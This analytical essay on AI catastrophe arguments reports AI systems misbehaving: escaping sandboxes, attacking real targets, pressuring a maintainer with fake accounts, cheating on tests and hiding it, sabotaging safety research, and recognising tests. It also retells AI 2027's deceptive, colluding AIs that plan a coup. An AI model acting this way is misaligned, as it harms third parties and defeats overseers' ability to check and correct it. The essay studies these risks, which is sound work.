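Critics of the book can point out that today's AI learns human concepts. Language models, for example, learn that someone who wants to make people smile doesn't want a solar system full of smiley faces. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2001, when he wrote that if an AI fully understood how people judge what is friendly, its designers might not need to compromise. Developers can now train a model to act on a concept of kindness it already has, instead of defining kindness from scratch. That removes a large part of the problem as he described it in 2004.

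However, an AI can have the concept without acting on it, as happened in July 2026. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. The testers had deliberately left its internet access on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real harm.

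Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were not real people, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in other companies' models.

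The same gap appeared in another set of AISI tests, where models cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that each of the five models cheated at least once in its 475 runs. Some worked out whether an action counted as cheating and then did it anyway. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that training matters more than ability. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

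In these cases people had given the models harmless goals, such as retrieving a piece of data, and the models tried to get forbidden access as a means to those goals. This behavior is what the argument about goals and means predicts, though on a small scale. It isn't evidence that the models have long-term aims of their own.

A fast takeoff would weaken the reply about human concepts. People have learned to apply words like "harm" and "consent" to situations they have met, but a far superhuman AI would have options that nobody has written about, such as subtly changing what millions of people want. In a slow takeoff, people could watch how the AI applied these concepts to each new kind of case and correct it, while in a fast one the AI would have to extend the concepts by itself.

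### Correcting one generation before the next

Developers have recently reduced some kinds of bad behaviour very quickly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the AI. The model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The recent models Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 3.3% and 5.1%.

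The rate for Mythos therefore fell about twelvefold between June and November 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people can see this fault and that the systems are too weak to stop them correcting it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise tests.

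Corrections also take time. AISI and Anthropic published their investigations of the July incident on 23 October, about twelve weeks after it came to light. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Another problem went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. One case happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed some records.

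A fast takeoff weakens this reply more than any other, because the reply depends almost entirely on having time between generations of AI. If each generation took three months, people could just about finish a twelve-week investigation of a faulty system before the next generation arrived, but if each took two weeks, six would pass in that time. By then the faulty system might have helped to train its successors, and the latest might be capable enough to hide the fault or resist having it corrected. A pause could restore some of the time between generations.

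### Using AI to align AI

AI could also do much of the alignment work, and it already does some. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes per record, one person working full time would have needed more than 400 years. Claude found no other cases as severe as the four already known.

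OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to look for failures in other models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. Human testers would probably have missed some of this.

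An AI that does safety research has to be trustworthy itself. AISI tested whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage such research that had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. These percentages don't show how often the models would start sabotage themselves. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with safety research, although refusals had been common in AISI's earlier tests.

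It is also hard to tell whether an AI has done the research well, because nobody can fully test a plan for aligning a far superhuman AI until such an AI exists, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof. AISI warned that cheating is especially dangerous in work like this, where success is hard to verify. When asked, the models in its cheating tests admitted to wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time.

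In a slow takeoff, researchers could use a model they had studied for years to check a slightly more capable one. In a fast takeoff, the trusted model would soon be too weak to check the newest one, and the newest would have to do most of the alignment research. People might then have a few days to judge thousands of pages of work by a system whose motives were in doubt. AI would speed up alignment research as well, but developers can measure ability much more easily than trustworthiness, so ability is likely to advance faster.

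### Models that recognise a test

A low rate of bad behaviour means less if a model behaves well because it suspects a test. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, as a careful person might. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

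Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model able both to deceive and to recognise tests might act harmlessly until its release, and that this gets harder to detect as models become better at hiding what they know. A model could also deliberately do badly on tests. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes Anthropic's concern that a misaligned model might hide its abilities to improve its chances of release or reduce its monitoring.

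Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, however. In a study published in November, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar cases from real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57 to 84% of test cases, compared with 5 to 24% of real ones.

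The models seem to have misjudged what the test was for. They respected warnings 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting them, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rates. The sample was small and the matching was approximate. A model with hidden aims might also behave differently from these six.

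AI agents have also failed in real work. Infobae reports that an agent inside OpenAI switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had apparently taken the instruction to include the alerts. This looks more like a misreading than an attempt to gain power, but it still weakened the monitoring that people relied on.

### From today's tests to far superhuman AI

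Failures in tests are stronger evidence than successes. One clear case of an AI attacking real people shows that its training did not reliably prevent such attacks, whatever the AI believed about its situation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even if the model reasons that everything is simulated.

A clean result proves much less. If a model passed all 1,800 scenarios in a test, testers could be 95% sure only that its failure rate was below about one in 600, and only in situations like those tested. A superhuman AI might make millions of important decisions, some in situations no tester had imagined.

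A model that fails less often can still be more dangerous. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi notes of an earlier model that the most aligned model so far can be the one whose failures matter most, because people give it more important work and watch it less closely. If failures became twelve times rarer but each did a hundred times as much damage, the expected harm would be about eight times greater.

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its current models as low. It had rated the risk as very low until incidents over the summer made it less certain, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. Part of its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they probably couldn't do much harm in secret. This is reasonable for present systems, but the argument gets weaker as they improve and would not apply to an AI far above human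 level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the low rating but notes that Mythos 5.2 already has stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors.

Tests of this kind therefore can't confirm or refute the book's prediction about superintelligence. Better evidence would have to come from studying how models work internally, because a system waiting for a chance to pursue dangerous goals would behave well until then. Anthropic already uses some research of this kind when it assesses its models' alignment. If researchers could reliably identify a model's goals this way, they could look for dangerous ones before the model was capable enough to act on them.

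## The AI 2027 slowdown scenario and the 2026 appeals to slow down

People need enough time to correct one generation of AI before the next arrives, and in 2026 the heads of several AI companies said publicly that they needed more. The best-known account of what a slowdown might achieve is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the company races ahead and its AI kills everyone by 2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In the other, the company slows down and people survive.

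### How the slowdown starts

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they make a year's progress in AI algorithms every week. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and its trainers often couldn't tell an honest answer from one that only looked honest. Its goals are to continue its research and gain influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

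When an older model, Agent-3, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment work, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do it badly. Detectors that read Agent-4's internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception when its task gives no reason for them. The evidence isn't proof, but the safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind.

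A whistleblower then leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. Congress summons executives, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which votes 6–4 to slow down. The members stand to lose a lot of power by slowing down, so the good ending depends on at least six of them voting against their own interests.

### Rebuilding the AI

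OpenBrain first cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who isolate versions of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its earlier work. The versions all claim that the work is too complicated for people to understand, but they can't coordinate their lies, so the details contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal workings and had hidden this from them. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

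The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can read. This makes it less capable than Agent-4, so it speeds up AI research 20-fold instead of 70-fold. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without writing down its plans. The researchers try one training method after another, reading the resulting models' reasoning to see which rules they have really adopted. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which has the goals they intended. People can't follow the reasoning of the next model, Safer-3, but Safer-2 can. Safer-3 designs Safer-4, which is far better than the best people in every field by April 2028.

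In the other ending, AI reaches that level in December 2027, so the slowdown delays it by only about four months. The delay matters because the researchers solve alignment in that time, which nobody has yet done in reality. They are still not sure they have succeeded. AI wrote most of the evidence that Safer-4 is safe, and if the evidence is wrong, people will find out too late. The slowdown gives the researchers better tools for the final step, but they still get only one try at it.

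### The bargain with China

OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down. To restore it, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to close the five next-largest American AI projects and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. The heads of the other companies cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. In notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that if they had refused, the takeover would have been a political and legal nightmare.

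American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspection agency. Engineers think they could verify an agreement, but neither government trusts the other, and the talks fail. DeepCent can't slow down without falling further behind, so it picks an alignment method that looks promising and ends up with a misaligned AI. Both countries start building robot armies.

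The two countries' AI systems settle the rivalry. In July 2028 the Chinese system secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and offers to betray the country for a share of the resources in space. The two systems write a peace treaty for the public and a secret one for themselves. To enforce both, they design a new AI and chips that can run only that AI. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, but the Chinese leaders hear only about the public treaty. Around 2030 their government falls in a bloodless coup that the AI systems had planned for years.

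China then holds democratic elections, and countries join a world government that the United States obviously controls. But people outside the United States have almost no say in this outcome, which makes it hard to call the singularity positive for them.

### Who holds power at the end

The Oversight Committee now has between ten and twenty members, about half of them technology executives and half government officials, including the President. The whole committee must approve any change to the AI's rules. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for them to plot with the AI's help. In the 2028 election, the committee gives both main parties equal access to superhuman advice.

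Most people become much better off. Robots and AI do more and more of the work, everyone who needs a basic income gets one, and many diseases become curable. But wealth becomes far more unequal, and the government runs a superhuman surveillance system. The public version of Safer-4 also has undisclosed instructions to improve its users' opinion of AI.

The story leaves open whether the committee eventually hands its power to Congress and the public or keeps it forever. If the committee keeps power, people will be comfortable but unable to change how they are governed.

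The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, as the more plausible one. It then looked for a path from the same starting point to a future in which people stay in control, which Kokotajlo and Lifland say was harder. The group thinks slowing down is the better choice at the branch point, but it doesn't recommend the way its characters do it. It calls the technical assumptions optimistic and says the slowdown ending also requires luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". The ending is therefore useful as a list of what would have to go right, but it provides little evidence of how likely that is. The group has since changed its dates more than once, but the list doesn't depend on them.

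### The appeals of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitments to pause development even if its rivals did not, but by June it was asking for coordination between developers. According to The Journal (2026), Anthropic warned that the human role was narrowing at each step of AI development, but said that fully self-improving AI was not inevitable.

In July 2026, staff at several leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI down. The letter didn't ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* (thezvi, 2026) reports 1,095 signatures by 28 July, from about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's and DeepMind's.

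The danger also became more concrete that summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their intended environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

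Anthropic's chief executive published the most prominent appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could go wrong together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

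Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly agreed that development should be slower. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could delay the release of new systems, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version of a slowdown would not stop AI from speeding up its own development, because a company can use an unreleased system for AI research.

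President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a slowdown. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump described AI as a race with one winner and probably no second place.

### What the companies committed to

Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside every leading company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an agreement that includes authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. For the second, he wanted the US government to exempt the companies from competition law so they could discuss limits. He thought a worldwide speed limit on self-improving AI was barely possible, and compared it to the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles.

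The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely made it look bad. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. In practice, thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says, the companies have let evaluators in without giving them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators also have no power to slow a company down if they find it is moving too fast.

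On 29 September, six technology executives and Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Huang was one of the six, and Trump continued to support rapid development. Huang and Trump could sign without changing their minds because the accord doesn't limit the speed of development.

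Anthropic took its first steps to slow itself down in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for a legal speed limit. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) gives the details. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and put the general release of new leading models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

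Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations separate self-improving AI from a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, whereas six of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The real delay would be shorter, since older models could continue the research during each wait.

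A fixed wait matters more as AI speeds up. A 75-day wait makes a six-month generation about 40% longer, but a two-week generation more than six times as long. The wait would also set a minimum generation time, which by Toby Ord's theorem rules out growth to infinity by any fixed date. These effects require every leading developer to obey the same rule, and so far only Anthropic has adopted one. Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between mid-October and 18 November.

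Anthropic's critics wanted much more. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also pointed to the commitments Anthropic had dropped in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause the same month.

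### Talks between governments

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to China's account, both countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

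Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement on 30 November. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact would help governments decide when to slow AI development, but would not itself limit the speed.

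A limit would need a way to catch cheats. *AI 2027* describes several. In the simplest, both countries switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it. If one country secretly kept 5% of its computing power running, its research would continue at roughly 5% of the old speed, so a year's progress would take about twenty years. But switching everything off would be enormously expensive. Chips that report what they are running would cost less, but each country would have to let the other help design them and inspect them regularly.

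### The case against slowing down

The most direct harm from delay is that people die before new cures arrive. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose advanced AI could prevent 20 million of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. A one-year delay would then result in 20 million preventable deaths, about 0.24% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

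That threshold is low if the danger is as large as some insiders believe. Infobae reports that a safety lead at Anthropic puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand should reach the opposite conclusion, because a delay could remove at most that much risk. The calculation also overstates the harm of a slowdown, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing AI during it, and new drugs would need trials even without one.

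A second objection is that less careful developers would catch up. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. He therefore wants to combine any slowdown with tighter limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. thezvi thinks the American lead is more secure than it looks, because catching up with a leader is easier than getting ahead of it.

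thezvi also notes that this is an objection to a pause that China doesn't join, and would like Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. If nobody has solved alignment, reaching superhuman AI first is no protection anyway. OpenBrain stays ahead in the race ending, and its AI kills Americans along with everyone else.

A badly designed pause could also make the eventual takeoff faster. *We're not ready* warns about a ban on large training runs that lets companies keep improving their algorithms and buying more chips. If better software kept doubling training efficiency every 4.5 months during a two-year ban, companies could use a roughly 40-fold gain as soon as the ban ended. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* agreed that stopping and then removing every limit at once would be dangerous, but said nobody was proposing this. Amodei's waiting period avoids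 part of the problem because it restricts both training and the use of AI to improve algorithms.

Opponents of a pause have also argued that alignment researchers learn most from the newest models, so a pause would leave them studying systems too weak to be informative. Amodei thinks this argument was right in 2023, when pausing to study the existing models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack other computers, so researchers have plenty to study without building anything stronger.

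The objection about control is harder to answer. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but had no plan for aligning the officials who could switch it off. He and others also think strict rules would favour companies rich enough to help write them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doubts that the leading company should decide how fast everyone develops AI.

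Amodei's legal proposals would partly address these concerns. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for the harm they cause even if they follow the rules. But neither measure would restrain a government that used its authority over AI to entrench itself. In *AI 2027*, for example, the slowdown that saves humanity also leaves a committee of fewer than two dozen people in charge of the only superhuman AI in the country. Racing wouldn't avoid this concentration of power either, since the winner could be a single company without even a committee in charge.

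### Which of the scenario's conditions exist in December 2026

| What the good ending needs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People notice misalignment while they can still stop the AI | Met so far, with systems much weaker than Agent-4 |
| The public finds out | Met: companies have disclosed incidents and staff have spoken out |
| Somebody has the authority to stop development | Not met in practice: the accord is voluntary, and Trump has only suggested a ten-member committee |
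| Those in charge slow down at a cost to themselves | Barely met: Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks |
| The leader can afford to lose time | Partly met: a lead of 6 to 12 months over China, but much less over American rivals |
| Outside experts join the work | Partly met: evaluators check the work but don't redesign the AI |
| People can follow the AI's reasoning | Not met: Amodei says researchers understand a tiny fraction of what happens inside models |
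| Alignment works and carries over to each successor | Not met |
| Nobody can steal the AI | Uncertain: Anthropic delayed training partly to improve security |
| Rival American companies stop or join in | Not met |
| The United States and China avoid war and reach an agreement they can check | Partly met: talks and a channel for incidents, but no limits |
| Whoever controls the AI keeps elections fair and later gives up power | Not yet tested |
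| People who lose their jobs get a share of the gains | Not met |

The missing authority may be easier to supply than the table suggests. In the story, the White House creates the Oversight Committee within weeks of the leak, and a real government could also act quickly in a crisis. But no vote or emergency law can produce a working alignment method on demand.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain doesn't slow down until AI has made its algorithmic research about 50 times as fast, and by then its staff can barely follow the work. The heads of the leading companies asked for a slower pace in 2026, when progress at Anthropic was only about twice as fast as before. Human researchers still direct most of the work at that speed, so extra time would be far more useful to them now than it was to OpenBrain's staff in October 2027.

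## Forethought's problems that remain if AI is aligned

In the better ending of *AI 2027*, the AI does what its owners want, but most people may never regain a say in how they are governed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, of the research nonprofit Forethought, argue that alignment would leave many problems of this kind unsolved. They reject the common view that people either lose control of AI or align it and let it fix everything else.

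### A century of decisions in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in a decade, the pace Amodei forecasts for biology. To show what this would be like, they imagine everything discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 arriving by 1935. Astronauts walk on the moon in 1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months and ends with the atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

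Rapid technological progress would create problems because people and institutions would not speed up with it. People would still need to sleep, read and argue, and elections and court cases would still take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A president would have to deal with forty years' worth of new technology in a four-year term. AI advisers could help, but people would still have to understand the advice, and a parliament would have to vote on it.

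They base this pace on how fast research labour could grow. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI's grows about 25-fold, because each year models need a tenth as much computing power to run and companies have 2.5 times as much of it to run them on. If AI's effort equalled that of people and kept growing at this rate, the total would be 13 times as large a year later. This counts only thinking, so delays in laboratories and hospitals would still slow progress. But even a threefold speed-up would fit twelve years of change into a four-year political term.

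### Seizing power without soldiers or workers

Dictators have always needed other people to fight for them, collect their taxes and run their offices, and those people can refuse. If machines do these jobs, a ruler no longer needs anyone's consent. Workers also can't pressure the ruler by striking, because the ruler's income comes from automated factories.

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains how this would work in an army. Soldiers normally obey, but they can question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal, so a bad order from the top doesn't automatically spread through the ranks. Air forces are already developing drones that follow a single crewed aircraft, in place of pilots who could have refused an order. If machines also replace the officers who coordinate the drones, and then the officers above them, one person could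 end up commanding the whole force.

Suppose a coup needs five commanders, and each has a 30% chance of joining it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is about 0.2%, compared with 30% if the coup needs only one commander. Real officers watch what the others do, so the difference would be smaller, but every person the army removes makes a coup easier. A hacker or a misaligned AI could also take over the whole force by gaining control of that single point.

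Alignment doesn't prevent a coup, because plotters could use a perfectly obedient AI army to carry it out. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before that of AI seizing power by itself, because an AI could take over a country more easily with help from people who already have power there.

Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard for military AI from the control of nuclear weapons. Codes can prove that an order is genuine. Dividing the force limits how much of it any one person or hacked system can reach. The third kind blocks some orders, either by requiring several people to approve them or by building the force to refuse illegal ones. Commanders have good reason to want the codes and the division, which protect their own control, but they tend to resist anything that lets others overrule them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that someone must decide in advance what a military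 AI should do if the president's orders seem to conflict with the constitution, and how sure it must be before it refuses, because an AI that refuses too easily would also be a control problem.

By late 2026 this danger was well known, but there was very little to prevent it. In January Amodei warned that a handful of people might operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. In March the US government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not remove safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, as Homeland Security News Wire's *From Oversight to Coercion* recounts. A supplier's refusal is therefore a much weaker check than a soldier's, at least while the government can buy from someone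 else.

The same month Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a law that would require human involvement in killings by autonomous weapons and in nuclear launches, and would ban using AI to spy on Americans (SlashGear's *Mixing AI And The Military Can Be Dangerous*). In October the Center for American Progress was still asking Congress to put such limits into the 2027 defence bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Requiring human involvement protects civilians from faulty machines but does little against a coup, because a human plotter can meet the requirement. Preventing a coup requires involving several people who don't all owe their jobs to the same leader.

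Safeguards against coups can also help someone stage one. A commenter on Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* suggested that leaders who fear a coup might install their own allies to supervise the AI companies. This is a good reason to divide supervision among courts, opposition parties and outside auditors instead of giving it to a new agency under the president.

### Values that nobody can change

Regimes have usually ended because a leader died, supporters lost faith or a rival won. Advanced AI could weaken all three causes. A government could copy an AI official's values exactly, so the official would never waver or retire. AI could read everyone's messages and perhaps detect lies, which would expose opponents before they could organise. Two countries could build machines to enforce a treaty for ever, even if both came to regret it. Parents might eventually be able to alter their children's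 brains so that the children never doubted the family religion. If a single world government did these things, no rival state would be left to overthrow it.

A small drop in a regime's yearly chance of falling would make it last much longer. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has an even chance of surviving for 34 years. If surveillance and loyal machines cut that yearly chance to 0.01%, it would have an even chance of surviving for about 6,900 years.

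Good intentions do little to prevent people from making bad values permanent. A well-meaning European government that fixed its values in 1925, before most of the century's movements for equal rights had won much support, would probably have preserved colonial rule. People today presumably have blind spots as well. Some permanent commitments would be valuable, such as a ban on biological weapons that no country could break, but the danger is greatest when a rule also prevents people from discovering that it was a mistake.

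Most of the work on this problem in 2026 was research. Between April and June, Forethought published papers on how early choices persist, why AI behaviour may be hard to change once companies have settled it, and what developers should put in their written specifications of a model's behaviour. Researchers still disagree about which outcomes to prevent. The author of *Here Are The Pathways*, a post about lock-in, accepts in the discussion of the post that concentrated power isn't always bad, but finds it hard to say what a good version would look like, so focuses on preventing the worst ones. That seems sensible, since people who disagree about the ideal government can still agree that nobody should make a government impossible to remove.

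### New weapons

An aligned AI helps its user, who may be an army or a terrorist. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make engineered diseases easier to produce and to give countries much larger arsenals. They calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. This is about right, since eight billion tightly packed drones would fill a building 100 metres long, 80 metres wide and 20 metres high if each took up 20 cubic centimetres.

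Even a purely defensive invention could start a war. A country with a missile shield that worked could launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation. Its rivals would know this and might strike before the shield was finished. Protection against disease is less likely to provoke anyone, but even with excellent AI advice, governments would need time to stockpile protective suits and install ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air.

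In November 2026, governments at a conference in Geneva agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had urged them to act before armies came to depend on such weapons. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, and the delegates replaced the word "negotiate" with "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the conference president, who called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of discussion. If technology advanced ten times as fast, ten years of discussion would span as much weapons development as a century does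 at the current pace.

### The status of digital minds

Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think commercial pressure will make it harder to find out. Customers want companions that seem to have feelings, so companies will build AI that acts as if it has them. But a company that owns millions of AI workers would benefit if they denied having feelings or said they loved to serve. In either case, what the AI said about itself would be poor evidence of whether it was conscious.

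Ordinary rights don't fit beings that can be copied. If every running copy had a vote, a thousand uploads that doubled their number each month would outnumber humanity in under two years. It is also unclear what counts as killing someone who has a saved copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest protections for such beings, including a right to be switched off permanently, so that owners couldn't reload a copy that had asked not to come back. They would also consider banning attempts to simulate living people without their consent. Such a ban is easier to justify than most rules about digital minds because it protects humans, whose rights nobody disputes.

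Giving AI rights could make a takeover more or less likely. An AI that can own property and refuse work has less reason to deceive people to achieve its goals. But it also starts with more power, and concern for its welfare might stop researchers from using some methods of testing and controlling it.

American lawmakers have mostly moved towards ruling out rights for AI. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, who said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". Idaho, Utah and several other states have passed or considered similar laws. Maynard mainly worries that companies will blame their AI for accidents. That is reasonable to prevent, but California has done so with a narrower rule. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed or used an AI can't escape liability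 by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). That rule leaves the question of personhood open. If a court applied a broad ban on AI personhood to all software, people who uploaded themselves could lose every right they had.

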